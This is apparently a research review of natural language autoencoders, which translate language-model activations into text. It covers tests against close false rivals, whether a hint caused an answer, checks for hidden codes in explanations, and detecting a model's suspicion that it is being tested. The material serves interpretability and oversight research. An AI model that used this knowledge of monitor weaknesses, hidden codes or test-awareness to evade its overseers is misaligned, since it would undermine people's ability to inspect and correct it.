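The translation that best preserves a listener's beliefs may not be the one that leads to the right action. In the researchers' example, there are three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, and a small one with many sides. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "few" and "many". The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". If "many" replaces "hexagon", the listener considers the hexagon and the small shape equally likely, so D is log(1/0.5), or 0.69. If "few" replaces it, the listener rules out the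 hexagon, and D is infinite. Yet only "few" ensures that the listener pulls the right lever, "large", so someone who judged translations by actions alone would choose the word that creates a false belief.

Matching beliefs also limits how much translation can harm cooperation. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a listener who acts sensibly on their beliefs loses at most √(2D) on average. When D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. The hexagon's D of 0.69 gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

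In the hardest test, two simulated cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. A listener received a message and two possible situations, and had to choose which one the message came from. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. An English listener chose correctly for 57% of the messages translated from agents' vectors, and an agent chose correctly for 61% of the messages translated from English. Without translation, agents chose correctly for 85% of each other's messages, and the English listener for 77% of people's. Translation worked better for naming colours. The English listener was a simple model of human judgement that agreed with real people 77% to 83% of the time.

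### Finding the true account among close rivals

In a game, the researchers know what situation the speaker was in. Nobody has a full list of what is true of an activation, so Denamganaï used claims that the conversation itself settles. The experiment covered 96 conversations for Qwen2.5 7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes a short, true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user did.
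2. It edits this account into as many as eight rivals, each with one or two false claims. In one rival, a "reality-shifting" adventure became a "time-traveling" one.
3. A judge ranks the accounts using either the transcript, one activation from near the end of the conversation, or the NLA's explanation of that activation.
4. The judge's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5.

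A judge can beat 0.5 without any evidence, because an edited sentence may read less naturally than the original. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation, and used the result as a baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An AI judge that read the explanations of Qwen's activations scored 0.615, compared with a baseline of 0.563. The gain was 12% of the maximum possible improvement over that baseline (0.052 / 0.437). With a baseline of 0.5, it would have been 23%.

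In an easier version, the false accounts came from other conversations, so the judge only had to recognise which conversation the evidence described. The reconstructor can also act as a judge, by turning the explanation and each account into activations and choosing the account with the closest match. These are the gains for Qwen:

| Judge and evidence | Right conversation | Close rivals | Close rivals, true account reworded |
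|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| AI judge, NLA text | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, NLA text | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe, activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

Judges that used the NLA text or the activation could usually tell which conversation it came from, with gains of 58% to 74%. The exception was a small model that only checks whether one text implies another. The judges did far worse against close rivals. With the NLA text, the AI judge gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript. The reconstructor and the probe lost nearly all their gain when the true account was reworded, so they had mostly matched its wording rather than its claims.

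The transcript scored high partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a judge with the transcript had rejected. Still, the differences were clear enough for the small model to gain 63% from the transcript. A stronger defence of NLAs is that the probe did little better on the same activation, so the activation may not have held the missing details in an easily readable form. People also usually read explanations from many positions, while these judges had only one.

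A private code does not explain the failure. Gemma's reconstructor used the explanations from Qwen's NLA just as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. With the explanations from Gemma's NLA, Gemma's reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Both NLAs did poorly against close rivals.

Other readers did no better. On Gemma, an activation oracle's answers gave the AI judge a 19% gain against close rivals, and the logit lens gave it 7%. On Qwen, the logit lens gave no significant gain. The oracle result is weak evidence of how well oracles answer specific questions, because Denamganaï gave the oracle only the request "Describe this text." and used a layer it had not been trained on. The oracle and the NLA also described different things. An AI judge found that 71% of the concepts in the oracle's answer had no support in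 the NLA's explanation of the same activation.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

A reader can check every claim in the lineups against the transcript, without an NLA. A second experiment concerned whether a hint changed the model's answer, which the transcript alone can't show. Suppose Qwen answers B to a multiple-choice question. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D, it answers D, so the hint changed its answer. In a control case, the professor favours B and the model still answers B. Both transcripts contain a hint and a matching answer, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint mattered.

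Judges had to choose between an account in which the hint caused the answer and one in which the model would have given that answer anyway. Denamganaï noticed that hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints often pointed to the right one. A judge who knew the correct answers could therefore score 0.82 on one set of questions without any information about the model. To remove this advantage, Denamganaï also calculated a separate score using only the cases in which every hint was wrong.

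The activation just before the answer contained the information, since a linear probe scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. Yet none of the more than 1,000 NLA explanations at that position mentioned a hint, and no judge gained more than 8% from them. Judges gained at most 5% from the oracle or the logit lens. The explanations at the end of the hint did describe it, but they did so whether or not the hint changed the answer.

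This failure is more serious than the first, because an NLA could have added something missing from the transcript. But the main test used only one position, and a different one might reveal more. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also tested whether NLAs can reveal that a hint misled a model. Results on its auditing tests improved when NLAs could use activations from several layers and positions and other changes were made. The paper also found that all auditing results improve early in training, but long training can make some of them worse.

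### Hidden codes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already checked their NLAs for hidden codes. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. If the text had carried a code in its exact wording or order, the FVE should have dropped sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summaries and rewrites that removed contradictions lowered the FVE more, but they also removed information.

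In a similar test on Qwen's NLA, Denamganaï measured how far each change to the text moved the reconstruction, as a percentage of its distance from an unrelated activation's reconstruction. A typical paraphrase moved it by 2%, while shuffling all the words moved it by 15%. But one paraphrase in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and a person could not tell from the text which ones would.

These tests can detect a code that depends on particular words or their order, but not a consistent swap of meanings. If an NLA used "money" and all its synonyms and translations to mean rivers, paraphrasing or translating the text would leave its score unchanged. To detect the swap, someone has to check the text against a case where they know the answer.

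Claims about the input text are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and compare each with the text. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% about named things and 24% about details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention.

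They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. But mistakes can recur too, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbaliser describes all of them.

The reconstructor can help check claims, but only weakly. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but there were many exceptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and accepts it only if reversing it makes the reconstruction clearly worse. According to Denamganaï, only about 2% of the prominent claims from a released NLA passed. Some of the claims that failed may have been true but made little difference to the reconstruction.

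Training doesn't reliably remove false claims. The NLA that independent researchers started on deliberately false summaries reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but an AI judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible. The judge found 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% right after its warm start, so reinforcement learning had made its claims less plausible while improving reconstruction.

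Training did remove some unwanted text. When the researchers ended every warm-start summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the activation can help identify that activation, which may be why such claims survive. Both NLAs also usually quoted the last token correctly, the part that matters most for reconstruction. The study used one small model and relatively little data. The Opus NLA was more accurate on all three kinds of claim, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

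### Claims about what the model suspects

Nobody can check a claim about a model's suspicions against the transcript, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect how strongly Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They then looked at whether the explanations changed too. They flagged a transcript if the explanation for any of 50 random tokens referred to a test.

This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a suspicion in writing. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. The researchers made the prompts more realistic in 11 evaluations, and the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them.

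The steering result is the strongest of the three because it comes from changing the model's activations directly. In the other comparisons, the NLA may have picked up features of the prompt. One explanation counted as suspicion even though it only described the task as matching the format of a well-known coding benchmark. The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure it was being tested.

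### Leads for an investigation or grounds for oversight

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLA text mainly as a source of hypotheses. They read it for themes, distrust single details, and confirm what they find by other methods. This worked for Opus 4.6's Russian replies because the researchers could search the training data for the suspected fault. A false lead would have wasted some of their time.

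Oversight requires more, because someone may have to act on the text when nothing else can confirm it. It also requires few false alarms. If the 4% rate from the ordinary coding sessions held more widely, 10,000 harmless transcripts would produce 400 false alarms. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs bring back the problem they were supposed to solve, because an NLA explanation, like a model's written reasoning, is a text that someone still has to verify.

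An evaluation by Blank and colleagues, which Denamganaï cites, shows why both views are reasonable. A model had to give the chemical symbol for element 26, which required it to identify iron without naming it. On tasks like this, NLAs often revealed the unstated step, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. These explanations would have been useful to a reader who could check them against the text, but misleading without that check.

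The evidence therefore supports using NLAs to find leads, but not relying on unverified explanations for oversight. Better reconstruction alone is unlikely to change this. Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to help a judge distinguish true accounts from similar but false ones. Lek and colleagues separately measure how informative the explanations are, how well the context supports their claims and how well written they are, so that an improvement in one quality can't hide a decline in another.

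### A procedure for testing a channel

The following tests apply to any method that turns activations into text, and each rules out a different explanation for apparent success.

1. Use cases with known answers, such as an injected concept or a hint whose effect a second run reveals. If the method consistently swaps meanings, it will fail here even if it reconstructs activations perfectly.
2. Compare each true account with close false ones. This rules out success that comes only from recognising the general topic.
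3. Repeat the test with evidence from another case. Any success that remains comes from clues in the accounts, such as awkward edits. This doesn't catch every shortcut. In the hint experiment, replacing the evidence also removed the question, so the baseline could not reveal that knowing the right answers was enough.
4. Reword the text and give it to an independent judge, one that took no part in training the method. If the judge still succeeds, the result doesn't depend on a private code between the trained parts.
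5. Edit the text, write the change back into the model, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the text describes something the model uses, and not just information that happens to be present. This also tests whether the model takes a person's words as intended, as plug-in evaluation does for new words. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.
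6. Ask people to predict what the model will do with new inputs, including some where the true account and a close rival lead to different predictions. Give a second group explanations from unrelated cases. If the first group does better, the text helps people, and not only AI judges, to understand the model. A simulated person is not a full substitute, since the listeners that Andreas and colleagues built disagreed with real people on 17% to 23% of judgements.
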